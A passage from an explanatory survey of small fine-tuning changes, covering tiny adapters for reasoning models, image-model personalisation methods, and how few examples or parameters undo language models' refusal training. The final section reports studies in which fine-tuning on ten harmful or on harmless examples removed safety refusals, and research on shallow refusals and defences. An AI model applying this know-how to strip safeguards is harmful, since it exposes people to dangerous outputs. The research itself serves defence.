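| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |

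On these figures, training 13 parameters gives about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gives 87% of it. But the average counts small tests as much as large ones. Nearly two-thirds of the gain from training 13 parameters comes from two competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 70 problems between them.

A bigger difficulty is that the model's reported starting score on GSM8K differs. In the first series, Morris and colleagues put it at 76% before training, and training 13 parameters raised it to 91%, a gain of 15 points. In the table, the model starts at 88.2% and gains 3.6 points.

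The scores for no training and full training come from an earlier study, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which measured them on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model that has only been pretrained. Morris and colleagues label all the scores as the Instruct version's, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. If the three columns for small adapters come from the Instruct version, the rise from 40.3 to 50.1 compares two different models.

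Kulkarni and colleagues tested both versions without any further training. They did it once with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the likeliest token, and once with random sampling. Averaged over the same six tests, their results come to:

| Untrained model | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 40.6 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.4 | 48.4 |

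The untrained Instruct version thus scores about as well as the model Morris and colleagues report after training 13 parameters. On GSM8K alone it gets 91.7% with greedy decoding, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The two teams used different limits on answer length, so a difference of a point or two means little. If Morris and colleagues trained the Instruct version, 13 parameters may hardly have improved it in this series. If they trained the base version instead, the gain is real, but they labelled the model incorrectly.

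The 76% is harder to explain. The marking program may have rejected correct answers because their format was unexpected, and training may mainly have fixed the format. Gan and Isola found that this kind of correction raised the score of a model with three billion parameters by 19 points.

### An independent test

Kulkarni and colleagues also trained their own tiny adapters, in 2,098 runs on ten models. The adapters clearly improved the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. With random sampling, the model solved 43.5% of the MATH-500 problems before this training. GRPO raised that to 57.8% with 16 parameters and 60.4% with 256, while a LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters reached 72.0%.

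However, with greedy decoding the untrained model already got 64.0% right, and the 16 parameters added only 3.7 points. Much of the small adapters' effect was therefore to make the model more reliably give answers it already favoured. Kulkarni and colleagues shared one vector across the whole model and set the learning rate by a formula, so a more careful search might have found better adapters of the same size.

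Kulkarni and colleagues were mainly interested in a different way of training. With only a few numbers to set, a program can search for good values directly, without working out how each weight affects the error. They used Bayesian optimisation, in which the program tries some values, scores the model on 256 random training problems, and fits a statistical curve that predicts the scores of untried values and how uncertain each prediction is. It uses the curve to choose which values to try next, and repeats the process about 400 times.

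With up to four parameters, this search matched or beat GRPO on most models and used about 30% as much computation. It also needs no more memory than running the model. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, the search fitted for all four of the larger model designs, while GRPO fitted for only one. The search's advantage faded from eight parameters upwards, and it fell behind GRPO at 64 and 256. On the Instruct models it did slightly worse than GRPO, because a lucky score sometimes counted as an improvement.

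One of its successes was with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The model scored 41.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, partly because many of its answers ended in endless repetition. A search over two parameters raised the score by 27 points. Part of the gain came from stopping the repetition, which required no new mathematical ability.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

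Tiny adapters work much less well with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning. When Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reproduce example solutions to GSM8K problems, it scored 83% with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120. Reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95% with the same numbers of parameters. Supervised fine-tuning needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to match it. Both methods started from the same model, so the doubt about the 76% baseline affects the size of these gains but not which method gained more.

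Morris and colleagues explain the difference by the amount of information that each method asks an adapter to absorb. In supervised fine-tuning, the error for an example y is

−Σ log p(yₜ)

where p(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the example's token at position t. Every token that the model finds unlikely adds to the error. Some of those tokens matter to the mathematics, and others reflect only the writer's habits, such as putting "hence" where the model would put "so". Training has no way of telling them apart, so a small adapter spends much of its capacity on wording.

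In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and the only new information is the score. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, and less when the result is predictable. A model that is right half the time gets a full bit from each score, one that is right 90% of the time gets 0.47 bits, and one that is always right gets none. Wording habits unrelated to correctness appear in both right and wrong answers, so their effects largely cancel out over many samples.

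Thinking Machines had already made a similar calculation. Its researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of feedback. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for that model has three million parameters, far more than it needs to store that feedback. As predicted, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning.

The same calculation does not explain why 13 parameters can be enough, because it only gives an upper limit on how much reinforcement learning can teach. In the GSM8K experiment, the program marked 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 answers, which could provide up to 90,000 bits of feedback, while 13 parameters of 16 bits each hold only 208. For 208 bits to be enough, the useful change must itself have a very short description. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for example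 by writing longer solutions.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) later tested the argument about bits more directly in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a "teacher", a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B with a rank-64 LoRA adapter. They then trained a "student", the same model with a TinyLoRA adapter instead. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token, which is far more feedback than one mark per answer. If a small adapter could learn only from sparse feedback, the student should have done badly.

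It did better, with training scores in mathematics that were on average 10% higher than those of TinyLoRA trained directly with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. Detailed feedback is therefore not an obstacle in itself. It may matter more that the student learned from its own answers, so it had no one else's wording to imitate, and that its teacher was a modified copy of the same model. Morris and colleagues had noted that supervised fine-tuning might behave differently on a model's own output. The experiment weakens the explanation for their finding that small adapters struggle with other people's solutions, but not the finding itself. It also needed a large adapter to discover the better behaviour first.

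Zhu and colleagues extended the evidence beyond mathematics to programming, general knowledge and database queries. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy, even when every trained number was rounded to one of five values (about 2.3 bits each). Morris and colleagues had found that 32-bit numbers worked better than 16-bit ones, even at the same total file size. The two results are compatible if training needs more numerical precision than the finished adapter does.

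The rounding was meant to prove that the students had learned something general. The proof uses a bound like the one for RoBERTa's fine-tuning, except that the limit on the gap grows with √(C/m), where C is the adapter's compressed size in bits and m is the number of training problems. Because the adapters were very small and each subject had at least 439,000 problems, the formula gives useful figures. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the untrained model. For a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same model, the formula gave no guarantee. The guarantee applies only to new problems of the same kind as those in training.

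### Why Qwen responds so well

Most of the striking results with tiny adapters come from Qwen models. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, the three-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K, while the Llama model of the same size averaged 60%. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved.

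Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing a 2025 study by Mingqi Wu and colleagues on contaminated test data. Alibaba's reports describe pretraining data that improves Qwen's mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what later training adds. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main reinforcement learning experiments for this reason.

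Zeng and colleagues trained all the weights of ten base models and saw signs of the same thing in how the models reasoned. Qwen2.5-7B already broke problems down and checked its work before reinforcement learning, and did so about as often afterwards. Mistral-Small-24B almost never checked or reconsidered its answers at first, but by the end it did so in about half of them. A change like that is presumably harder to fit into a few numbers than a slight push towards habits a model already has.

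Tests by Kulkarni and colleagues support this. With up to four parameters, GRPO raised the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on GSM8K and MATH-500 by less than two points. Llama and Mistral had room to improve, because a rank-32 LoRA adapter added about 19 points to each on GSM8K with greedy decoding. TinyLoRA apparently could not make the useful change. Exposure to mathematics cannot be the whole explanation, because the scores of DeepSeek-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text, also changed very little.

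The rank-1 result from Thinking Machines is better supported, because it holds for Llama as well as Qwen. The results with a few dozen parameters or fewer mainly show that some models already have skills that a very small change can bring out, which is different from teaching them something new. Morris and colleagues also found that larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance. They suggest that models with a trillion parameters may need only a handful trained for many tasks, but the largest models they tested had about eight billion.

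### What an adapter cannot learn

What an adapter can learn depends as much on its frozen parts as on how many parameters it trains. An ordinary LoRA adapter can learn to respond to any directions in a layer's input, up to r of them. LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA can respond only to the r input directions taken from the original matrix, and can change the output only along the r matching directions. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments. Higher values made TinyLoRA worse, perhaps because a few trained numbers cannot control so many directions.

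In supervised fine-tuning on a lot of data, even LoRA can have too few parameters to keep up with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models on two large sets of example answers, using LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, and compared the results with full fine-tuning. At high ranks, the error fell as fast as it did with full fine-tuning. At low ranks, it kept pace at first and then fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner it slowed.

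Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, reported the same pattern when it trained models to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples with about 1,000 output tokens each, while ranks 8 and above kept up.

LoRA's performance depends on which matrices it changes and how many examples each update uses, as well as on the number of parameters trained. Thinking Machines found that LoRA did much worse when it changed only the attention matrices, which bring in information from other tokens, than when it changed only the remaining matrices, even with the same number of trained parameters (about 250 million in Llama-3.1-8B). In some experiments, large batches also hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

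Two earlier studies had warned against treating LoRA as equivalent to full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA fell short on very large datasets, where fine-tuning resembles pretraining, but preserved more of the original model's abilities. Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues called the equivalence an illusion, and Morris and colleagues cite them for the view that LoRA changes a model only superficially.

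The results from Thinking Machines fit the first half of Biderman's title, since LoRA did learn less, though only once the data exceeded its capacity. They don't settle the second half, that LoRA forgets less, because Thinking Machines compared errors and scores on the kind of task it was training, and two models can match on those but have forgotten different things. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), cited by Morris and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. So if a model keeps its other abilities after reinforcement learning with a small adapter, the reason may be the training method, the adapter or both.

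## How few numbers can teach an image model a new subject or style?

An image model can learn to draw a particular pet from three to five photographs. To do this, common methods train between 768 and nearly a billion numbers. Most of the research behind these methods used early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight diffusion model released in 2022.

### One new word

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf et al., 2022) introduced textual inversion, which adds a word to the model's vocabulary and leaves its weights unchanged. To teach the model what a particular pet cat looks like, training gives the new word the vector of an ordinary word, such as "cat", as a starting point. It then adds noise to photographs of the pet, runs the frozen model with a prompt like "a photo of" followed by the new word, and adjusts the vector so that the model estimates the noise better. In Stable Diffusion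 1.5 the vector has 768 numbers, which take up 3 kilobytes. The user can then put the new word in any prompt, for example to get an oil painting of the cat.

One vector can be enough because the frozen model, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, can already draw a great deal. The vector only has to select something that some input could already make the model draw. Ordinary words reach only a small part of this range. A token chosen from Stable Diffusion's vocabulary of 49,408 supplies at most 15.6 bits of information, while a vector of 768 32-bit numbers can hold 24,576 bits. A learned vector can lie anywhere between the existing words and specify a combination of fur, face and colouring that has no name, as a colour code specifies a shade that the word "blue" does not.

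Gal and colleagues compared their vectors with human-written descriptions of up to 12 or 30 words. The single vector gave a better likeness, and the pictures followed the rest of the prompt better. Adding a second or third vector did not improve the likeness much and made the subject harder to place in new scenes. Vectors that ended training further from existing words captured more detail but were harder to use in new prompts.

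The method is weak on exact shapes. Gal and colleagues measured likeness with CLIP, a network that compares pictures mainly by their meaning, so a teapot with the right pattern but the wrong spout could still score well. The model also had trouble placing two learned subjects side by side. Although the result is tiny, training took about two hours on two graphics chips.

### Changing how text affects the picture

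In Stable Diffusion, text affects the picture through 16 cross-attention layers. At each position in the unfinished picture, a layer multiplies the image vector by one matrix to get a query. It multiplies each token's vector by two other matrices to get a key and a value. The layer then computes

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The softmax turns the match between a query and each key into weights that add up to 1. If "cat" scores 2 at some position and "sofa" scores 0, the weights are e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and 0.12, so that part of the picture receives mostly the value for "cat".

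With textual inversion, one vector has to determine the keys and values in all 16 layers. Methods that change the matrices can adjust each layer separately, so they can capture details that no single word vector could produce.

SVDiff makes the most restricted change of this kind, keeping all the singular vectors of a matrix and training only their strengths. A matrix with M rows and N columns therefore needs just min(M, N) numbers. Han, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the method throughout Stable Diffusion in *SVDiff* and got a 1.7-megabyte file, compared with 3.66 gigabytes for the full weights. It reproduced subjects from three to five pictures about as well as full fine-tuning did, and it worked better with a single picture. After full fine-tuning on one photograph of a dog, the model could no longer change the dog's pose, but with SVDiff it still could, though it sometimes altered the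 background.

Because of this restriction, SVDiff cannot add new directions or grow when a subject needs more capacity. *Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning* (2026) found that SVDiff preserved the model's original abilities well but could train no more than about 200,000 numbers.

 For the same reason, two subjects trained separately can interfere when a user combines them: both adjust the strengths of the same directions.

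Unlike SVDiff, LoRA can introduce new directions, and a higher rank lets it add more of them. The developer Simo Ryu was the first to try it on Stable Diffusion. At rank 1, it trains about 386,000 numbers, which take up 1.6 megabytes. It can work from the same few photographs as the other methods. Han and colleagues found that LoRA tended to learn too little when they used it to edit single pictures, but they expected its adjustable rank to help with subjects that require more learning.

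People usually apply LoRA only to the attention layers. Hugging Face's *Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models (LoRA)* traces this practice to the original experiments on language models. Thinking Machines later found it a poor choice for language models, but separate evidence supports it for image models. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion's main network and measured how much each layer changed. The cross-attention layers changed the most relative to their starting values, although they hold only 5% of the parameters.

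Kumari and colleagues built Custom Diffusion on this finding. The method trains the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers in full, along with a new word vector. Training takes as few as four pictures and about six minutes on two chips, and the trained weights take up 75 megabytes. It also uses 200 real pictures with similar captions to help the model keep the meanings of related words. Without them, a model trained to draw a "moongate", a circular garden gate, drew something like a gate when prompted for a moon.

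Custom Diffusion combines subjects well and can merge two separately learned subjects in about two seconds. It still fails to put a particular cat and a particular dog in the same scene, which is also difficult for the original model. The finished change to the weights is close to low-rank, and a version compressed to a fifth of the size worked about as well. But forcing the change to be low-rank during training gave worse results, so a change that can be stored in a compact form may still be hard to find by training in that form.

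### DreamBooth

DreamBooth, from Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, trains all the layers of the image network on three to five pictures. The prompt pairs a rare token, written here as [V], with an ordinary noun, as in "a [V] dog". Changing so many weights with so few pictures carries an obvious risk: the model may start to draw this one dog whenever a prompt mentions dogs. DreamBooth therefore adds a second term to the training error:

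```
total error = error on photos of the pet, with the prompt "a [V] dog"
              + λ × error on generated dogs, with the prompt "a dog"
```

The original model draws the generated dogs before training starts, and λ sets how much weight they get. Ruiz and colleagues tested the extra term on 15 subjects with Google's image model Imagen. They measured likeness with DINO, a network that is better than CLIP at telling apart two members of the same class. With the extra term, the likeness to the subject of images meant to show random members of its class fell from 0.664 to 0.493. The likeness of images meant to show the subject itself fell only slightly, from 0.712 to 0.684.

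DreamBooth can change every layer of the model, but it still relies on what the model can already draw. In a test on five subjects, likeness to the subject scored 0.744 when the prompt used the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with none. When the prompt called a backpack a "can", the backpack sometimes came out cylindrical. DreamBooth can also reproduce the training photographs too closely, or change a subject's colour to suit its surroundings.

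In the DreamBooth team's user study on Stable Diffusion, people preferred DreamBooth to textual inversion by 68% to 22% for likeness and by 81% to 12% for following the prompt. Kumari and colleagues compared the two methods using CLIP. Textual inversion scored higher than DreamBooth for likeness (0.827 against 0.776) but much lower for following prompts (0.670 against 0.781), which they attributed to it fitting the training pictures too closely. Both teams were comparing textual inversion with a method of their own, but they agree that it follows prompts less well than DreamBooth.

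### Counting the numbers

The differences in size are easiest to see when several methods change the same matrices, such as the key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers. Each matrix has 768 columns, to match the text vectors. The key matrices have 320 rows in five layers, 640 in another five and 1,280 in the remaining six, for a total of 12,480 rows. The value matrices have the same dimensions.

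- Training every entry, as Custom Diffusion does, takes 2 × 768 × 12,480 = 19,169,280 numbers. At four bytes each, that is 77 megabytes, close to the published 75.
- Rank-1 LoRA needs one number per row and one per column of each matrix: 2 × (12,480 + 16 × 768) = 49,536 numbers, or 198 kilobytes.
- SVDiff needs the smaller of the two dimensions: 2 × (5 × 320 + 5 × 640 + 6 × 768) = 18,816 numbers, or 75 kilobytes. Han and colleagues report a file of 84.8 kilobytes for these matrices.

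SVDiff needs fewer numbers per matrix than a rank-1 LoRA, but its file is usually slightly larger because it adjusts many more layers.

| Method | What training changes | Trained numbers | File size | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | One word vector | 768 | 3 KB | 3–5 |
| SVDiff | Strengths of existing directions, in all layers | About 0.4 million | 1.7 MB | 3–5 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | Two thin matrices for each attention matrix | 0.39 million | 1.6 MB | 3–5 |
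| Custom Diffusion | Cross-attention keys and values, and a word vector | About 19 million | 75 MB | 4 or more |
| DreamBooth | All layers | About 0.9 billion | 3–3.7 GB | 3–5 |

### Adapters with a dial

An adapter can also control an attribute, such as how cooked a plate of food looks. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, trained LoRA adapters for this from pairs of opposite prompts. For food, the adapter learns to make the model's noise estimate match

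ε(food) + η × [ε(cooked food) − ε(raw food)]

where each ε is the frozen model's estimate for that prompt and η sets the size of the push. If the three estimates at some point are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45, and η is 2, the target is 0.50 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.80. After training, the user multiplies the adapter's change by any number. Doubling it strengthens the effect, and a negative number reverses it. Pairs of pictures can replace the prompts when an attribute is hard to describe, such as the shape of an eyebrow.

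Attributes that often occur together in the training data are hard to separate. An age slider trained on a single pair of prompts also changed the person's apparent race or gender in 36% of pictures. Repeating the pair for people of different races and genders reduced this to 10%. With the same prompts but no limit on rank, the figure was 19%, so in this case training fewer numbers made the change more precise.

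Another slider made hands look more realistic. Raters judged the hands to be distorted in 62% of 150 pictures from the larger model Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 22% with the slider on. The slider was trained on prompts alone, so the model must already have been able to draw better hands than it usually did. Gandikota and colleagues also combined up to 50 sliders without an obvious loss of quality, though their evidence was mostly sample pictures.

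### Networks that write adapters

Training an adapter for each subject takes minutes. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, can predict an adapter from a picture almost at once. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2023) built a hypernetwork for faces in *HyperDreamBooth*. To reduce the number of values it had to predict, they shrank rank-1 LoRA further, using fixed random matrices to build its column from 100 trained numbers and its row from 50, much as in the measurements of intrinsic dimension. That makes 150 numbers per weight matrix and about 30,000 in all, or 120 kilobytes.

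The adapter the hypernetwork first produced captured general features such as hair colour but missed finer details. Another 40 training steps at a higher rank added them, and the whole process took about 20 seconds, 25 times faster than DreamBooth. Because of the higher rank, the refined adapter is larger than the 120 kilobytes of the first. The hypernetwork also had to be trained beforehand on pictures of 15,000 people, and the adapter's size does not include what it learned from them.

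The approach works for animals too. *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (2025) reports tests of a hypernetwork called HyperNetField on animal faces. DreamBooth with LoRA took about 180 seconds and scored 0.560 on DINO, a measure of likeness. HyperNetField scored 0.495 with no training on the new animal and 0.664 after about 20 seconds of training.

### Current practice

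Early versions of Stable Diffusion used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, with cross-attention layers to bring in the text. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers, the design behind language models (*IC-Custom*, 2025). In FLUX, text and image vectors pass through shared attention layers, so there are no separate cross-attention layers for a method like Custom Diffusion to train. LoRA is easy to apply to these newer models because it works on any weight matrix.

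Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) describes a typical case, an adapter for the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. At rank 4, it adds 4 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 24,576 numbers to each of 190 attention matrices, or 4,669,440 in total. That is 0.04% of the model's 11.9 billion, and at 16 bits per number it fits in a file of about 9 megabytes. Compressing the frozen weights to 4 bits each cut the memory needed for training from 26 gigabytes to about 9, whereas full fine-tuning would have needed an estimated 120. Training took 41 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

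The sample pictures look like Mucha's work, but they are the only evidence of quality. Mucha's posters are widely reproduced, so FLUX's pretraining data probably included many of them. The adapter may mostly have strengthened a style the model could already draw, and an unfamiliar style might take more numbers.

Sliders also exist for newer models. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a small LoRA on very little data for an image-editing version of FLUX. Applying the LoRA with a positive or negative sign switches the lights in a scene on or off.

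Better models still face a trade-off between likeness and flexibility. *Equilibrated Diffusion* (2026) still describes word vectors as poor at capturing spatial structure. Several methods instead feed information about the subject into the self-attention layers, where parts of the picture draw on one another. These methods tend to copy the reference picture so completely that the result no longer follows the prompt.

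## How much of a model's refusal training can a small change undo?

In 2023, ten harmful training examples were enough to undo most of one chat model's refusal training, and harmless examples can weaken refusals too. Low intrinsic dimension may help explain this, since adjusting a few hundred numbers can be enough to fine-tune a language model. A few hundred may well be enough to switch off a current model's refusals too, but that doesn't follow from the dimension alone, which is a poor guide to how hard the change is to find.

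### From low dimension to fragile refusals

Refusing is a narrow choice between two kinds of text that a pretrained model can already write, a little like the paraphrase task for which RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trained numbers. This suggests that a small change to the weights should be enough to undo refusal training, and that making it should take little compute.

But a change can be small and still hard to find, just as a six-digit code is short but can take a million attempts to guess. Nobody could find RoBERTa's 207 numbers by guessing, but training finds them because each example shows which way to move each number. Refusals are easy to undo if a few examples give good directions for adjusting the numbers, however many there are.

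A low measured dimension shows that training succeeded at least once, since the dimension is measured by training the model. It doesn't show how many examples or updates that training took. Morris and colleagues trained their 13-parameter adapter using 90,000 marked answers, whereas the ten-example experiment on Llama described below adjusted about seven billion weights in five updates.

Defences aim to make this search harder, so a defence could succeed even if a small harmful change still existed. A developer can't remove every set of weights that would make the model comply with harmful requests, because the weights from before refusal training are one such set. But the developer might be able to make an attacker's training examples move the weights in the wrong direction, or make the attack require far more examples. The TamperBench benchmark tests how well such defences resist tampering.

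### A handful of harmful examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained the models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

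| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The test requests did not appear in the training data, so the models had learned to comply in general. Both developers had put far more work into safety training than was needed to undo it. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes only surface-level changes.

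These models are now old, but a more recent paper, *RefusalGuard* (2026), reports that as Llama-3.1-8B was trained on ten harmful examples, harmful requests activated its internal refusal-related directions less and less, and the directions themselves moved. How much harm a model can do once it stops refusing depends on what it knows, which is why the Safety Gap Toolkit compares models' dangerous abilities with and without their safeguards.

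### Erosion by harmless fine-tuning

The 2023 study also covered fine-tuning by people who weren't trying to remove the refusal training. After one pass through a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers, the share of answers rated most harmful rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A second harmless dataset had a slightly smaller effect. Mixing 500 refusal examples into the first dataset reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

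*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by simple geometry, unrelated training should rarely weaken refusals. Suppose that refusals depend on 1,000 sensitive directions in a model with seven billion weights. On average, only one seven-millionth of the squared length of a random change to the weights lies in those directions. Having fewer sensitive directions should therefore make accidental damage rarer, even though it makes refusals easier to remove deliberately, because training on harmful examples moves the weights along those directions.

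Springer and colleagues explain the accidents by the curvature of the new task's error surface. Take a model with one ordinary weight, x, and one weight, y, on which refusals depend. Both start at 0, and the error on the new task changes as −x − xy. At the start, changing y makes no difference to the error, so training moves only x. Once x has grown, however, raising y reduces the error too, and training begins to move it. If t is the training time, x grows roughly as t and y as t²/2:

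```
t = 0.1:   y ≈ 0.005
t = 0.2:   y ≈ 0.020
```

Close to the starting weights, the damage to refusals grows with the square of y. Doubling the training time quadruples y, so it multiplies the damage by 16. More generally, Springer and colleagues prove that early in training, damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time under three conditions. There must be only a few sensitive directions, with damage rising steeply along them. The first training step must barely move the weights in those directions, and the curvature of the new task's loss must then turn training towards them.

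Their experiments support the first condition, but measuring the third on a large model took too much computation. The proof therefore shows how harmless training could damage refusals, but not that the damage usually happens this way. They also measured how far each fine-tuning run had moved two small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, along the sensitive directions. This distance mostly separated the datasets that did a lot of damage from those that did little in ordinary fine-tuning, but not with LoRA.

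Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on newer models in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned two models on harmless instructions, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA, and measured how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Model and training | Before | 100 harmless examples | 5,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
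| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Training all the weights also damaged the model's other abilities. Llama's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, when guessing gets 25%. A company would notice that its model had stopped working. The LoRA figures are a better guide to careful fine-tuning, because the LoRA-trained Llama still scored 65% on the same test after 5,000 examples. It kept nearly all its knowledge, so a company could easily miss that it had lost many of its refusals.

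In these experiments, fine-tuning fewer parameters weakened refusals less. LoRA preserved refusals almost completely when the dataset was small, but this protection wore off in Llama as the dataset grew. Extra refusal training beforehand gave only limited protection. A version of Llama trained on 10,000 additional refusal examples complied with no harmful requests before fine-tuning, but with 59.6% of them after all its weights were fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples.

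One possible explanation is that a few harmless-looking examples happen to weaken refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with refusal training. Compliance usually rose less than with random examples, but it still ended above 52% in every case. Avoiding the worst examples therefore helps somewhat, but ordinary examples cause most of the loss of refusals.

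Harmless training also seems to leave much of the refusal mechanism in place. When Guo and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of the damaged model favoured different words, the score for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and higher. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten refusal examples were enough to bring compliance back to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

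Copying the last layer's state from the intact model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original lead of refusal over compliance. This is weak evidence of where the damage arose, because almost nothing comes after the last layer except the conversion of its state into word scores. Copying the states of earlier layers restored less, which is stronger evidence that much of the damage arose late in the network.

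### The opening words of an answer

Refusals usually begin with a stock phrase. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also measured how much token probabilities differed between chat models and the pretrained models they were built from, at each position in a harmful answer. Most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

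The first few tokens of an answer strongly affect whether the model refuses. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to as little as 2.1%. Pretraining had already made the model unlikely to help after such a phrase, so refusal training can get most of its effect by making the phrase a likely start to the answer.

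A small change can undo much of a model's refusal training by making the model less likely to open with an apology. Suppose 2% of answers that open with an apology are harmful, compared with 70% of all other answers. If the model apologises 99% of the time, 2.7% of its answers are harmful. If it apologises only 20% of the time, 56.4% are harmful, even though its behaviour after each kind of opening hasn't changed. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the largest changes were in the opening tokens.

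Ordinary refusal training gives a model little practice at refusing after the first few words of an answer. The example answers people write don't start by helping with a crime and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with an apology almost never goes on to write harmful text, so it almost never gets a low score for doing so. Qi and colleagues added examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and this made the model more resistant to several kinds of jailbreak.

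They also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits changes to the opening tokens, which made refusals last longer. This defence changes how the model is fine-tuned, so it works only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses it. A provider can build it into a fine-tuning service, and a careful company can choose it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

Later work suggests that refusals are shallow because of how developers train models, and that they can be made deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that models' internal states still differ between harmful and harmless text deep into an answer, most clearly at the special tokens that mark the start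 of the assistant's turn. Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a signal for harmfulness that could persist when a jailbreak had suppressed refusal.

The 2024 results also weaken one of Guo and colleagues' arguments. When they started a damaged model's answers with an apology, compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 extra refusal examples, which they took as a sign that its safety training had survived. But a pretrained model with no safety training behaves in much the same way, so the drop is weak evidence that the training survived. Recovery after ten refusal examples is better evidence, though a comparison with a model that had never learned to refuse would make it stronger.

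### One direction or several?

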